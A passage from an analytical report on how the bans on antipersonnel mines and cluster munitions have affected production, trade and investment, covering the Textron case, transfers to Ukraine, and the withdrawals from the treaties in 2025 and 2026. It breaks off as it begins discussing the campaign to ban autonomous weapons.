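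A supply ban may limit how many mines armed groups lay even where they can make their own. In Colombia, where armed groups' use of mines is among the heaviest in the world, the army reported destroying 3,958 antipersonnel mines between January and August 2024. India's army laid about 500 times as many along its border with Pakistan in 2001-02. The comparison is loose because the Colombian figure excludes mines that soldiers did not find, but the gap is far too large for those to explain. Making mines by hand is slow, so a group without factory-made mines will struggle to lay a continuous minefield along a border, though it can still make a village's fields and footpaths too dangerous to use.

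## Production, trade and investment

A state with its own arms factories can withstand a ban on buying weapons from treaty members far better than a rebel group can, but the ban may still cut it off from customers, suppliers and investors. The open trade in antipersonnel mines had almost stopped by the time the Ottawa Convention took effect. But states outside the cluster-munition treaty kept selling those weapons, and since 2023 they have shipped them into a major war.

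### The end of the open trade in mines

More than fifty countries had made antipersonnel mines before the treaty, and Italian firms were among the largest exporters in the 1980s. By late 2025, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counted 12 producers outside the treaty, including some, such as China, that may no longer be making mines. The number of producers is rising again as states leave the treaty, starting with Poland.

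Trade in antipersonnel mines fell further than production. For almost thirty years, hardly any government openly supplied them to another, until the United States sent some to Ukraine in November 2024. Secret deals are harder to rule out, as an allegation about Ethiopian mines in Puntland shows.

The treaty was probably responsible for about half of the end of the open trade in mines. The United States had suspended exports five years earlier, and several other non-members, including India, Israel and South Korea, also suspended theirs. They gave up little money, since a simple mine could cost as little as three dollars. But the treaty barred more than 160 states from buying mines, which closed most of the remaining market. It also made the suspensions harder to reverse, because a government that resumed exports would have had few respectable customers.

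### Who still makes cluster munitions

UN News reported in 2025 that 18 countries had stopped making cluster munitions, and all but Argentina are now members of the Oslo convention. Another 18 still make them or reserve the right to, according to Handicap International. These include all four holdouts, both Koreas, Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Türkiye and three members of the European Union (Greece, Poland and Romania). The list grew from 17 a year earlier only because researchers re-examined evidence of a 2019 rocket test and added Ukraine, so the increase does not show that production is spreading.

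Actual production is a better measure than reserving the right to produce. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists nine countries with evidence of production between mid-2025 and mid-2026, none of which belongs to the convention: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

Before the cluster-munition convention, at least 15 countries supplied more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others. Since the convention took effect in August 2010, researchers know of no member that has transferred any, except for purposes it allows, such as destruction or training. The convention therefore removed many sellers and buyers from the market, but the largest military powers stayed in it.

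The United States is the best case for judging how the bans affected a non-member. It had been one of the main exporters, it publishes its rules, and a publicly traded company made the last American cluster bombs.

### The one percent rule

The United States responded to the campaign for a ban by setting a reliability standard. On 19 June 2008, three weeks after governments agreed on the convention's text in Dublin, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which American forces, after 2018, would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, they needed a combatant commander's approval to use munitions that did not meet the standard.

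Almost nothing in the American stockpile met that standard. The stockpile then held about 5.5 million cluster munitions, containing more than 700 million submunitions. The policy also dealt only with duds, not the wide area that cluster munitions hit.

Still, the deadline changed what the Pentagon bought. The army stopped buying rockets filled with submunitions and paid for a new warhead that sprays tungsten fragments and leaves no duds. It also began disposing of large numbers of old shells. The timing suggests the treaty had some influence, because the Pentagon needed an alternative to offer allies who were about to sign.

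On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline, which was thirteen months away. His policy set no new date and let the services keep their old cluster munitions until they had enough better ones. Commanders could still approve the old ones for use. Despite nine years of notice, the army had not bought as many substitutes as it thought a war in Korea would require.

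By then, American forces had not used cluster munitions for almost eight years. They had used large numbers of them in Iraq in 2003. Their last known use was in December 2009, when a cruise missile scattered submunitions over a camp in southern Yemen and killed dozens of civilians. Their restraint since then is open to the same doubt as American restraint on mines, because cluster munitions work best against massed troops and vehicles, and the United States was mostly fighting insurgents.

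Congress was stricter about exports, which it first restricted in December 2007. It has renewed the restriction every year since 2009. Exporters may sell only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The buyer must agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present.

### Saudi Arabia and the end of Textron's production

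One American product, the CBU-105, met the export standard on paper. It was made by Textron, a conglomerate better known for Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. The bomb releases 40 small warheads, each with a sensor to detect vehicles and a mechanism that destroys the warhead if the sensor detects none. It comes close to the advanced weapons that the Oslo convention exempts, but the exemption covers only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. Members of the convention could not buy it, so Textron sold it to non-members, including India and Saudi Arabia. In 2013 Saudi Arabia ordered 1,300 of the bombs for $641 million.

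Saudi Arabia and its allies began dropping CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015. Human Rights Watch found some with warheads that had neither fired nor self-destructed, and documented attacks near villages. The bomb therefore failed both conditions of the American export law. In May 2016 the White House put a hold on further deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The next month the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against an amendment that would have written the hold into law.

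At the end of August 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. No other American company was making complete cluster munitions, so production in the United States ended.

### How investment bans and exclusion lists work

For years, campaigners had been urging banks and pension funds to stop financing Textron. Some members of the Oslo convention treat financing a manufacturer as a form of the assistance that the convention forbids. Belgium passed the first law against such investment in 2007, and ten other members have since passed similar laws. These 11 are a third of the 33 members that have passed laws specifically to carry out the convention.

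Laws against financing cluster-munition makers have gaps. The Dutch rules, in force since 2013, forbid financial firms to lend to a company that makes cluster munitions or to buy its shares. But they exempt funds that track a market index, as long as the banned companies make up less than 5 percent of the index. A large share of the world's pension savings is in such funds, and no single arms manufacturer comes near 5 percent of a broad index.

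Exclusion lists are voluntary. The best-known example is that of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which excluded Textron in January 2009. A council on ethics examines a company and recommends whether to exclude it. The finance ministry made the final decision until 2015, and the central bank has made it since. The fund then sells its shares before publishing the company's name and the council's reasons. Publication probably matters more than the sale, because smaller funds can copy the decision without doing the research themselves.

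PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, applied the same pressure to investors. Its reports named the companies making cluster munitions, the institutions that financed them and those that refused to. The 2016 edition found that 158 institutions had invested about $28 billion in seven producers. That total includes investment in everything the companies did. Most of the money invested in Textron, for example, paid for aircraft and helicopters, so the total is a poor measure of how much capital cluster munitions needed.

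### What made Textron stop?

Textron gave a commercial explanation. It told investors that orders had fallen, that sales of the weapon depended on foreign customers, and that the political climate had made it hard to get approval from the White House and Congress. It did not mention exclusion lists. A company has little reason to admit that campaigners changed its mind, so this omission proves nothing, but other evidence supports the commercial explanation.

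Textron kept making its cluster bomb for more than seven years after Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded the company from its investments. When one fund sells its shares, another investor can buy them, and the price barely moves unless a large part of the market refuses to own the company. The Pentagon had last budgeted for the weapon in 2007, so Textron relied on exports. Production ended three months after Textron could no longer sell to its largest customer.

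Investors may still have affected how quickly Textron gave up. The weapon brought in a small part of the company's annual revenue of more than $13 billion. A company with no orders might normally keep its production line idle and wait for a friendlier administration, which in Textron's case would have taken less than five months. Years of protests and exclusions by investors made waiting less attractive. Lost orders probably account for about four-fifths of the decision and investor pressure for the rest.

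But the lost orders also had a political cause. The White House held back the bombs because a customer had used them near civilians, and campaigners could cite a US export law and a treaty that most US allies had signed. Stigma therefore contributed more to Textron's exit through the government than through the stock market.

Investors seem to have had more influence in South Korea and Israel. Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe, spun off its cluster-munition business in 2020 and gave up control of it. Elbit Systems, a listed company, bought Israel's cluster-munition manufacturer, IMI Systems, in 2018 and said it would stop making the weapons. Neither company had lost its main customer, so reputation explains their decisions better than it explains Textron's.

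South Korea and Israel are both still on the 2026 list of active producers. The South Korean business continued under new owners, and Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, now makes cluster shells. Investors can pressure a listed company into dropping a weapon, but a government that wants the weapon can find a manufacturer that doesn't need those investors.

### American shells for Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 President Joe Biden approved the first shipment of cluster munitions to Ukraine. The artillery shells came from US Army stocks and arrived within a week. Biden said that Ukraine was running short of ammunition and that the United States did not yet have enough ordinary shells to send. His administration also considered cluster munitions especially useful against entrenched Russian troops.

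The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 percent of the submunitions would fail, which is more than twice the limit in the export law, even if its tests correctly predicted how they would perform in a muddy field. Biden used a power to waive such restrictions when the president considers it vital to national security, so the shipments were probably legal, although Truthdig's *New US Cluster Bombs Pose ‘Severe, Foreseeable Dangers’* describes the transfer as an apparent violation of the law. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) counts at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

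Congress could have stopped the transfers. Truthdig reports that 178 House members from both parties voted against them in 2023, 40 short of a majority of the full chamber. That is substantial opposition to arming a popular ally, but it did not prevent any shipments.

The export limit blocked sales of most of the American stockpile for 14 years, but it failed the first time a president badly wanted to send those weapons. Its main effect in 2023 was that he had to take personal responsibility for the decision.

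### Transit through Germany

Many of the states between American depots and the Ukrainian border belong to the Oslo convention. Germany is the most important, because the US army stores ammunition there, including cluster munitions. German broadcasters reported in 2024 that some of the shells for Ukraine had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany.

Whether Germany broke the convention depends on three of its provisions. Members may not transfer cluster munitions, but the text defines a transfer as both moving them across a border and handing over ownership and control. American shells that remain US property until they leave Germany do not meet that definition. Members must also destroy stocks under their "jurisdiction and control", but Germany does not control what the US army keeps in its own depots. The third provision, the ban on assistance, is much broader, and campaigners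 rely on it.

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argues that members should not deliberately assist any activity the convention forbids. She says Germany should tell the United States to remove its stocks and should oppose any transit through German territory, airspace or waters. Many members agree that the convention forbids transit and foreign stockpiles. Australia, Canada and Japan are among those that have disagreed. The German government has not treated the shipments as a breach.

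Germany has a reasonable defence for the storage, which began long before the convention existed. Its case on transit is weaker. A government that knows where a shipment is going and lets it through when it could refuse is helping it get there. Allowing cluster munitions to pass through on their way to the front is also hard to reconcile with Germany's duty under Article 21 to discourage their use.

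A host government can object successfully. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain around the time the two countries joined the convention. But in 2023 Germany was sending Ukraine large amounts of its own weaponry and wanted the Ukrainian army to have more shells. A German refusal would probably have delayed the American deliveries by only a few weeks while the United States found another route. Friction with allies had looked like a promising way for the ban to influence the United States as a non-member, but these deliveries caused almost none.

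### A new shell from Israel

The shipments to Ukraine used up old stock, but in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract, worth at least $210 million, to buy new cluster munitions from Tomer. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them (Mines Action Canada, *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination*, 2026), so the American order brought production back.

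The weapon is the XM1208, a 155-millimetre artillery shell with nine bomblets, each containing 1,200 pieces of tungsten. Older American shells of the same calibre carry 72 or 88 submunitions. Nine is below the Oslo convention's limit of ten, but the shell would still not qualify for the exemption, which also requires each bomblet to detect and engage a single target. The army's notice to manufacturers instead calls for a shell that can "effectively engage imprecisely located enemies within an area".

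Manufacturers say that fewer than 1 percent of the bomblets failed in tests, which would satisfy the American export law. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American advocacy group, told Truthdig that dud rates vary widely with how and where an army uses the weapon, and that companies often test under ideal conditions or in computer simulations. His scepticism has a good basis, because according to the United Nations, about 40 percent of the bomblets failed when Israel fired an earlier generation of American cluster munitions into Lebanon in 2006.

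The XM1208's smaller number of bomblets is more reassuring than its test results. If one in ten failed to explode, the shell would leave about one dud. An older shell with 72 bomblets would leave nearly two even at the Pentagon's figure of 2.35 percent, and about 29 at the rate seen in Lebanon. The new shell should therefore be considerably safer for people who return to the land after a battle, though it does not protect civilians who are there when it bursts.

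This is probably the campaign's clearest influence on a new American weapon. Campaigners for a ban were largely responsible for making dud rates a political problem, and designers responded to it. They did not address the objection that cluster munitions hit a whole area, because neither the Pentagon's policies nor the export law had ever required them to.

The army also wants the shell made in the United States. In late 2025 it invited bids from companies that could produce at least 30,000 shells a year, containing 270,000 bomblets. Handicap International found no evidence that American production had started by mid-2026. Letting production lapse delayed the army and cost it money, since it had to buy from Israel first. Textron's old line would not have helped much, because it made bombs for aircraft rather than artillery shells.

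### Türkiye's ten million submunitions

In August 2026 the American government told Congress that Türkiye wanted to pass on old US-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. A country that buys American weapons needs American permission to pass them on. The $256 million package also includes all twelve of Türkiye's M270 rocket launchers. *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* (Nazli, 2026) breaks down the cluster munitions as follows.

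| Munition | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS ballistic missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M509A1 203 mm artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |
| All three | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 |

The artillery shells, an obsolete type, contain more than four-fifths of the submunitions. The United States retired them in 1994, according to Babel's *Human Rights Watch called on the US to block the transfer*. Türkiye made some of the weapons under American licences from 1987.

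Firing all of these old submunitions would leave about 100,000 duds even if they met the 1 percent limit, and a million at a more realistic failure rate of 10 percent. By comparison, clearance teams across all the convention's member states destroyed 64,898 cluster-munition remnants in 2025.

Ukraine rejects the criticism. Iryna Mudra, a deputy head of the president's office, said that international law forbids indiscriminate attacks rather than particular weapons, and that firing cluster munitions at Russian artillery in an open field is self-defence. She also argued that the convention cannot bind the more than 70 states that never joined, which include the largest artillery powers. She is right that Ukraine, Türkiye, Russia and the United States have no duties under the treaty. But an open field in Ukraine is usually farmland, and submunitions that fail to explode there endanger the farmers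 who later plough it.

Congress had 15 days from 3 August to object to the transfer, which could go ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution against it. The State Department had already said it was prepared to approve it. Its notice, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), describes the missiles as old equipment that Türkiye wants to dispose of so that it can spend its money on modernisation. The House was in recess until 31 August and the Senate until 14 September (Tyshchenko, 2026, *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*). The period ended on 18 August without a debate or any formal opposition, so Congress let the transfer through.

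The munitions may not be delivered soon. Nazli reported on 3 September that Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara had said the negotiations were continuing. A senior source told the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet that the sale would take longer because it needed a further decision from Congress. That conflicts with the official notice, which listed delivery as planned for immediately after the 15 days. Cumhuriyet's *Ukrayna’ya mühimmat satışına ‘Rusya’ freni* concludes that Ankara was slowing the deal to preserve its balance with Moscow.

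Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had objected to the shipment, warning that it would seriously damage relations with both Türkiye and the United States. She also said the munitions would cause more casualties without changing the course of the war. If Cumhuriyet is right, a threat from Russia, the heaviest user of cluster munitions, has delayed this shipment more than the treaty has.

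Türkiye's promises did not prevent the request. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show* reports that the country had long declared it would not use or transfer cluster munitions. Like the American policies on mines, these were political statements that Türkiye could drop without notifying anyone.

Bulgaria has less freedom because, as a member of the convention, it must punish banned activity by its own companies, some of which would handle the exports. If it lets them take part, it will have helped to move more submunitions than many members ever owned. Türkiye and the United States can probably find other intermediaries if it stops them. Press reports had also described a Greek plan to supply Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another member, but researchers could not confirm any delivery.

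The public learned of the Turkish plan only because the transfer was large. American law requires notice to Congress for major equipment worth at least $14 million, or for other weapons and services worth at least $50 million. Nazli cites a Cumhuriyet report that governments often split sensitive sales into smaller batches to stay under these thresholds, and that the Turkish side was too incompetent to do so. There may therefore be other transfers that the public doesn't know about.

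### North Korea's sales to Russia

Russia also obtained cluster munitions from North Korea and fired them in Ukraine in 2025, though it is unclear when North Korea delivered them. In April 2026 North Korea twice tested ballistic missiles with cluster warheads.

The Oslo convention could not have stopped North Korea's arms trade with Russia, because neither country belongs to it or depends on arms suppliers that do. The UN Security Council had imposed a stricter rule in 2009, when it banned all North Korean arms exports with Russia voting in favour. That ban binds every UN member, but Russia ignored it once it needed ammunition. Universal membership of the Oslo convention would therefore not have been enough unless other states had been willing and able to enforce it against a permanent member of the Security Council.

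### What the trade effect was worth

The bans made antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions more expensive and harder to supply. Half of the countries that had made cluster munitions stopped. The Pentagon paid to develop substitutes, Textron closed its production line, and the US Army had to turn to Israel for new shells. Most governments can no longer buy either weapon openly, and companies with international investors have a reason to avoid making them.

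These effects came slowly, and stockpiles made up for much of the lost production. American factories had made no cluster munitions for seven years when Biden approved the first shipment to Ukraine, yet the shells arrived within days. Türkiye can offer ten million submunitions that have been in its depots for decades. In the first few years of a war, losing production lines and suppliers probably reduces what a large non-member can fire by no more than a tenth. The reduction should grow as the old stock runs out, but the stock also gives a government time to reopen factories.

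Destroying stocks is a more lasting achievement than closing factories, suspending exports or declaring a weapon unacceptable. A non-member that does all three but keeps its stored weapons can reverse those decisions in less time than it takes to build a new shell. Members of the Oslo convention have destroyed 179 million submunitions, almost 18 times as many as Türkiye wants to send.

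## The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A treaty member that has destroyed its mines or cluster munitions can build up a new stock only after leaving the treaty. No state had left either ban before March 2025. By late February 2026 there had been six withdrawals, all by NATO members that border Russia.

### Six exits in a year

Lithuania was the first country to withdraw. Its parliament backed leaving the Oslo convention on cluster munitions in July 2024 (Opanasenko, 2025, *Lithuania withdraws from the Convention on the Prohibition of Cluster Munitions*), and the exit took effect in March 2025. Later that month, ministers from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention on landmines, and Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave the landmine treaty, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED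 Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Oslo convention | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Ottawa Convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa Convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa Convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

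Leaving as a group probably made withdrawal easier, because each government shared the blame with four others. Lithuania had faced the criticism over cluster munitions alone. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (2025) expressed "deep regret" at an "unprecedented decision". *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued that leaving any humanitarian treaty weakens the protection of civilians in war.

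### The governments' reasons

Lithuania said in its withdrawal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), that it had been one of the first states to sign the Oslo convention in 2008 and had hoped the rest of the region would follow. Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland, Russia and Belarus never did. For more than a decade, Lithuania had therefore accepted a limit that did not apply to its most likely enemy or its closest neighbours in NATO. Its officials also argued that Russia was using cluster munitions and that Lithuania needed every available weapon to deter an attack.

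The five governments that left the Ottawa Convention also pointed to Russia. Finland said in a statement, republished by Counter-IED Report, that it based its decision on an assessment of its defence needs after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

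The main military argument for withdrawing is that mines could slow a larger attacker until reserves and allied troops arrive, which matters most to countries with small armies or long borders. Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants Poland to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours if a threat appears.

Russia's use of mines supports this argument only indirectly. Mines mainly help whoever is holding ground, and an army does not counter enemy mines by laying its own. Russian minefields help Russia keep land it has seized, which puts Ukraine at a disadvantage. But a Polish or Estonian minefield would be just as useful against an invader that had no mines. These governments changed their minds mainly because they thought an invasion had become more likely.

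### Would the mines help?

A campaign statement on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, argues that determined enemies can quickly breach an antipersonnel minefield. Armies do this with ploughs, rollers and lines of explosive charges fired across the field. An undefended minefield may delay them only briefly.

A defended minefield is much harder to cross than an undefended one. In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian troops with Western breaching vehicles tried to get through deep Russian mine belts in the south of the country. Russian artillery, helicopters and drones hit the vehicles as they tried to open lanes, and the offensive gained little ground. Its failure is strong evidence that minefields still work, but weaker evidence for leaving the Ottawa Convention, because the belts contained many antivehicle mines, which the convention allows.

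It is harder to tell how much antipersonnel mines add to a defence that already has antivehicle mines. They protect the larger mines and threaten small groups of infantry, on which Russia was relying more by late 2024. GAO found no evidence that US mines had hindered Iraqi forces in 1991, but the Americans were attacking in that war, whereas Finland and Poland expect to defend.

Ukraine is the closest comparison. Its army has laid antipersonnel mines even though this breaks a treaty and embarrasses some of the governments that arm it, so its commanders presumably find them useful. That doesn't show how useful the mines are, because an army short of soldiers may lay anything cheap that might slow an attack.

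The evidence on cluster munitions is also mixed. Humanity & Inclusion, which campaigns against them, cites a British defence ministry finding that they were poorly suited to the ground in Kosovo. It also reports that American units in Iraq in 2003 had to halt advances because of their own duds, which injured about 100 soldiers and 100 clearance workers. One US division afterwards called a common type "losers" and "relics" of the Cold War. These problems are worst for an advancing army. Lithuania's army would suffer less from them while it was defending, but it would have to cross its own duds if it counterattacked.

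Lithuania would also fire cluster munitions on its own territory. Its deputy defence minister, quoted by Space War, acknowledged their "immense destructive power" and promised to plan for collecting unexploded submunitions quickly after fighting. Similarly, all five countries would lay most of their mines near their own farms and villages. A farmer told Kyiv Post that Ukraine had 32 million hectares of farmland on paper, but that the war had left only 24 million usable, with the rest occupied or contaminated.

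Stockpiled mines do not endanger farmers, however, and Tusk has spoken of laying them only if a threat appears. The danger would come from laying them in a hurry, because troops with 48 hours to mine a border will find it hard to record every mine. American units did not always record theirs in 1991. All five states still belong to Amended Protocol II, the weaker agreement on mines, so they must try to keep such records and mark the minefields.

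The treaty also allowed other border defenses, including antivehicle mines, ditches, drones and directional charges that a soldier sets off. With all of these in place, antipersonnel mines would probably add a modest delay, and a longer one in forests and marshes where attackers have to come on foot. Finland and the Baltic states have a lot of both. Their governments are probably right that the mines would help, but they have not shown that the benefit would be large.

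### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention. A withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended, so on 18 July Ukraine told the UN Secretary-General that it had instead decided to "suspend the operation" of the convention from 17 July.

Other members rejected this for several reasons. The convention contains no procedure for suspension, and it prohibits mines "under any circumstances". At the launch of *Landmine Monitor 2025*, its researchers argued that this phrase came directly from the treaty banning chemical weapons, where its meaning was already settled (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). Allowing suspension would also make the rule on wartime withdrawal pointless, because a state at war could escape its obligations by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

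General treaty law gives Ukraine little basis for suspending the Ottawa Convention. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change. The parties to the Ottawa Convention clearly foresaw war, since the treaty includes a rule about withdrawing during one. Ukraine also can't argue that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined it.

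Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which clears mines and campaigns against them, was most worried about the precedent. Its international director, Rune Dale-Andresen, said in NPA's *States Parties Affirm* that accepting the suspension would have "opened a back door" for other countries to set aside their obligations in wartime. This objection is serious, because a ban on a weapon of war is worth little if members can suspend it when a war begins. Ukraine's moral case is stronger than its legal one, since it did not start the war and Russia accepts no such limit.

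### What the other members did

By December 2025, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia had sent formal objections to the UN Secretary-General. Ireland had objected directly to Ukraine, and NPA also counts New Zealand among the objectors. France, Australia and the United Kingdom also responded, but their messages are not officially recorded as objections. At least seven of the other 165 members therefore objected in writing.

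The members of the Ottawa Convention, also called the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. Ukraine stayed away. The convention's *Final report* (2025), the official record of the meeting, affirms that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". The members called on Ukraine to "further engage" and invited it to keep up a "cooperative dialogue", but did not announce any penalty or investigation.

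They used milder language about the five withdrawals, which they noted "with regret" and called a setback. But they also recorded that the five governments were "exercising their national sovereignty" and had promised to obey the law of war and keep supporting mine clearance. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said afterwards that the text was too weak. All five departing states were still members at the time and took part in the meeting, which may help explain the wording.

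The distinction makes legal sense, because the treaty allows countries to withdraw in peacetime but not to suspend their obligations. It also means that members were firmer with a country under invasion than with five countries at peace, one of which planned to make millions of mines.

Criticism was broader outside the meeting. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least 22 members that had expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, along with more than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 80,000 people who had signed a petition. The five withdrew anyway. Most of them were close allies of their European critics, who needed them to defend NATO's border with Russia and had little wish to punish them.

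Members met in Geneva again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Zambia presiding, according to allAfrica's *Soudan*. On the opening day, the vice-president of the ICRC (2026) said that any use of antipersonnel mines "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances" must be condemned. This wording covers Russia and also Ukraine, which by then had been claiming for more than sixteen months that the treaty was suspended.

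### Ukrainian production and use

Ukraine's breaches began before the suspension. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying more than 3.3 million antipersonnel mines. It accepted American mines in late 2024, and evidence grew over the following year that its forces were laying mines, although the scale was unclear. In December 2025 it was still investigating the reported mine use around Izium in 2022.

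For years Ukraine maintained that it did not make antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2026* describes companies and individuals making them for drones to drop. One organisation, DrukArmy, has mass-produced a 3D-printed mine called the "Wing" since at least June 2025 and claims to get its orders directly from the military. Ukrainian forces have also delivered mines by artillery. These details come from *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) by TASS, a Russian state agency with an obvious interest in the subject, but it was quoting *Landmine Monitor*. Human Rights Watch, which contributed to *Landmine Monitor*, also says that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines.

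Drones and 3D printers make it much easier to break a landmine ban in wartime. A government that had destroyed its stock and closed its factories would once have needed a long time to start making mines again. Now volunteers with printers and explosives can start within months, and the army can lay the mines by drone without sending soldiers forward.

The treaty still seems to have had some effect on Ukraine. A government that considered the treaty worthless could have ignored it, as Russia ignored the UN ban on North Korean arms. Ukraine instead looked for a legal justification and accepted a public argument with governments that support Ukraine. But there is little sign that membership has limited the number of mines Ukraine lays, except perhaps by delaying production early in the war.

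### New mines in former member states

Poland has the largest plans and intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers. Production became legal when Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026. It could begin as early as the end of that year, according to *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as quoted by Common Dreams.

Poland's land borders with Russia and Belarus are roughly 600 kilometres long, so fifteen million mines would be about 25,000 per kilometre. Finland plans one million for a border more than twice as long, or fewer than 800 per kilometre. The Polish figure is so high that it probably includes large reserves or mines for other countries. Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, and a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams named Ukraine as a possible customer. Poland could now sell the mines legally, but Ukraine would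 break the convention by accepting them.

Latvia and Lithuania have also indicated that they intend to develop or acquire antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch mentions such plans for all five countries except Estonia, and it does not list any of the five as having laid mines since leaving the treaty.

If Poland and Finland carry out their plans, they will together make about 16 million mines, equal to more than a quarter of the 55 million that states have destroyed under the treaty since 1999. The treaty's gains now look less permanent. The plans may shrink, though, as large arms orders often do when budgets tighten. The mines would also be stored by governments that say they still accept the law of war, which is less dangerous than Myanmar's army having them.

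### The states that joined

Other countries were joining the Ottawa Convention while the five were leaving. According to Landmine Monitor, the Marshall Islands ratified it on 12 March 2025 and Tonga acceded on 25 June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice. They were the first new members since 2017. Neither is likely to fight a land war, and the Marshall Islands has no army, so they gave up nothing of military value.

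Lebanon's accession on 1 May 2026 is more impressive because it came during a war between Israel and Hezbollah on Lebanese territory, and Israel has never joined the convention. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told The National that Lebanon had recognised that protecting civilians "means upholding international law, not abandoning it".

Lebanon also had practical reasons to join. Much of its south is already contaminated, and members can ask each other for help with clearance. It has until November 2036 to finish. Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that meeting that deadline would require releasing about 0.8 square kilometres of land a year, compared with 0.22 in 2025. Lebanon's army is also much weaker than Israel's and would gain little from mines against an opponent that does much of its fighting from the air, so Lebanon gave up less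 by joining than Finland would have by staying.

### Where the ban gave way

In mid-2025 eight members of the Ottawa Convention had a land border with Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left, and Ukraine declared a suspension. Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally, stayed. None of the other 158 members left.

The members that withdrew, all on Russia's western border, had come to expect a land war with a much stronger neighbour. Bordering a holdout is not enough to drive a member out. Canada and Mexico border the United States, Bangladesh and Bhutan border India, and Afghanistan and Tajikistan border China, yet all six have stayed. Japan and the Philippines also have disputes with a holdout, China, but those are at sea, where landmines have little use.

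Norway is the main exception. It belongs to NATO and borders Russia in the Arctic, yet it stayed in both bans and objected to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban. Its example shows that bordering Russia did not force a state to leave, though staying was easier for Norway because its border is only about 200 kilometres long and far from most of its population. Norway also hosted the 1997 negotiations on the landmine ban and the 2008 signing of the cluster-munition ban, which gives its politicians more reason to defend them.

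Finland and Poland were the last two European Union members to join the Mine Ban Treaty, both in 2012. Their membership depended on a judgement about Russia that the invasion of Ukraine overturned.

A partial ban can therefore be stable for decades while its members do not expect to fight a country outside it. If some members begin to expect such a war, the ban can weaken first among them, where the weapon is also most likely to be used. The convention lost only 3 percent of its members in 2025 and 2026, but these included most of the members for which the ban on use was likely to matter in a European war.

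The withdrawal rule may have led some governments to leave sooner, because a cautious government has to leave while it is still at peace, based on a forecast that may be wrong. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the countries that had left to rejoin soon, according to Diena.lt's *JT*. They could rejoin at any time, but they would then have four years to destroy every mine they had bought since leaving, except a few for training. The more Poland spends on its 15 million mines, the harder it will be for a later government to rejoin.

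## The attempt to ban autonomous weapons by the same route

Campaigners first tried to apply the landmine model to artificial intelligence in 2013, when they called for a ban on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. A drone is autonomous in this sense if its software can pick out a truck and strike it without a person's approval, but not if a pilot steers it into the truck. Some autonomous weapons predate modern AI, such as the guns on some warships that automatically fire on incoming missiles, but AI greatly widens the range of targets that an army could leave to a machine.

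### The campaign and the expert talks

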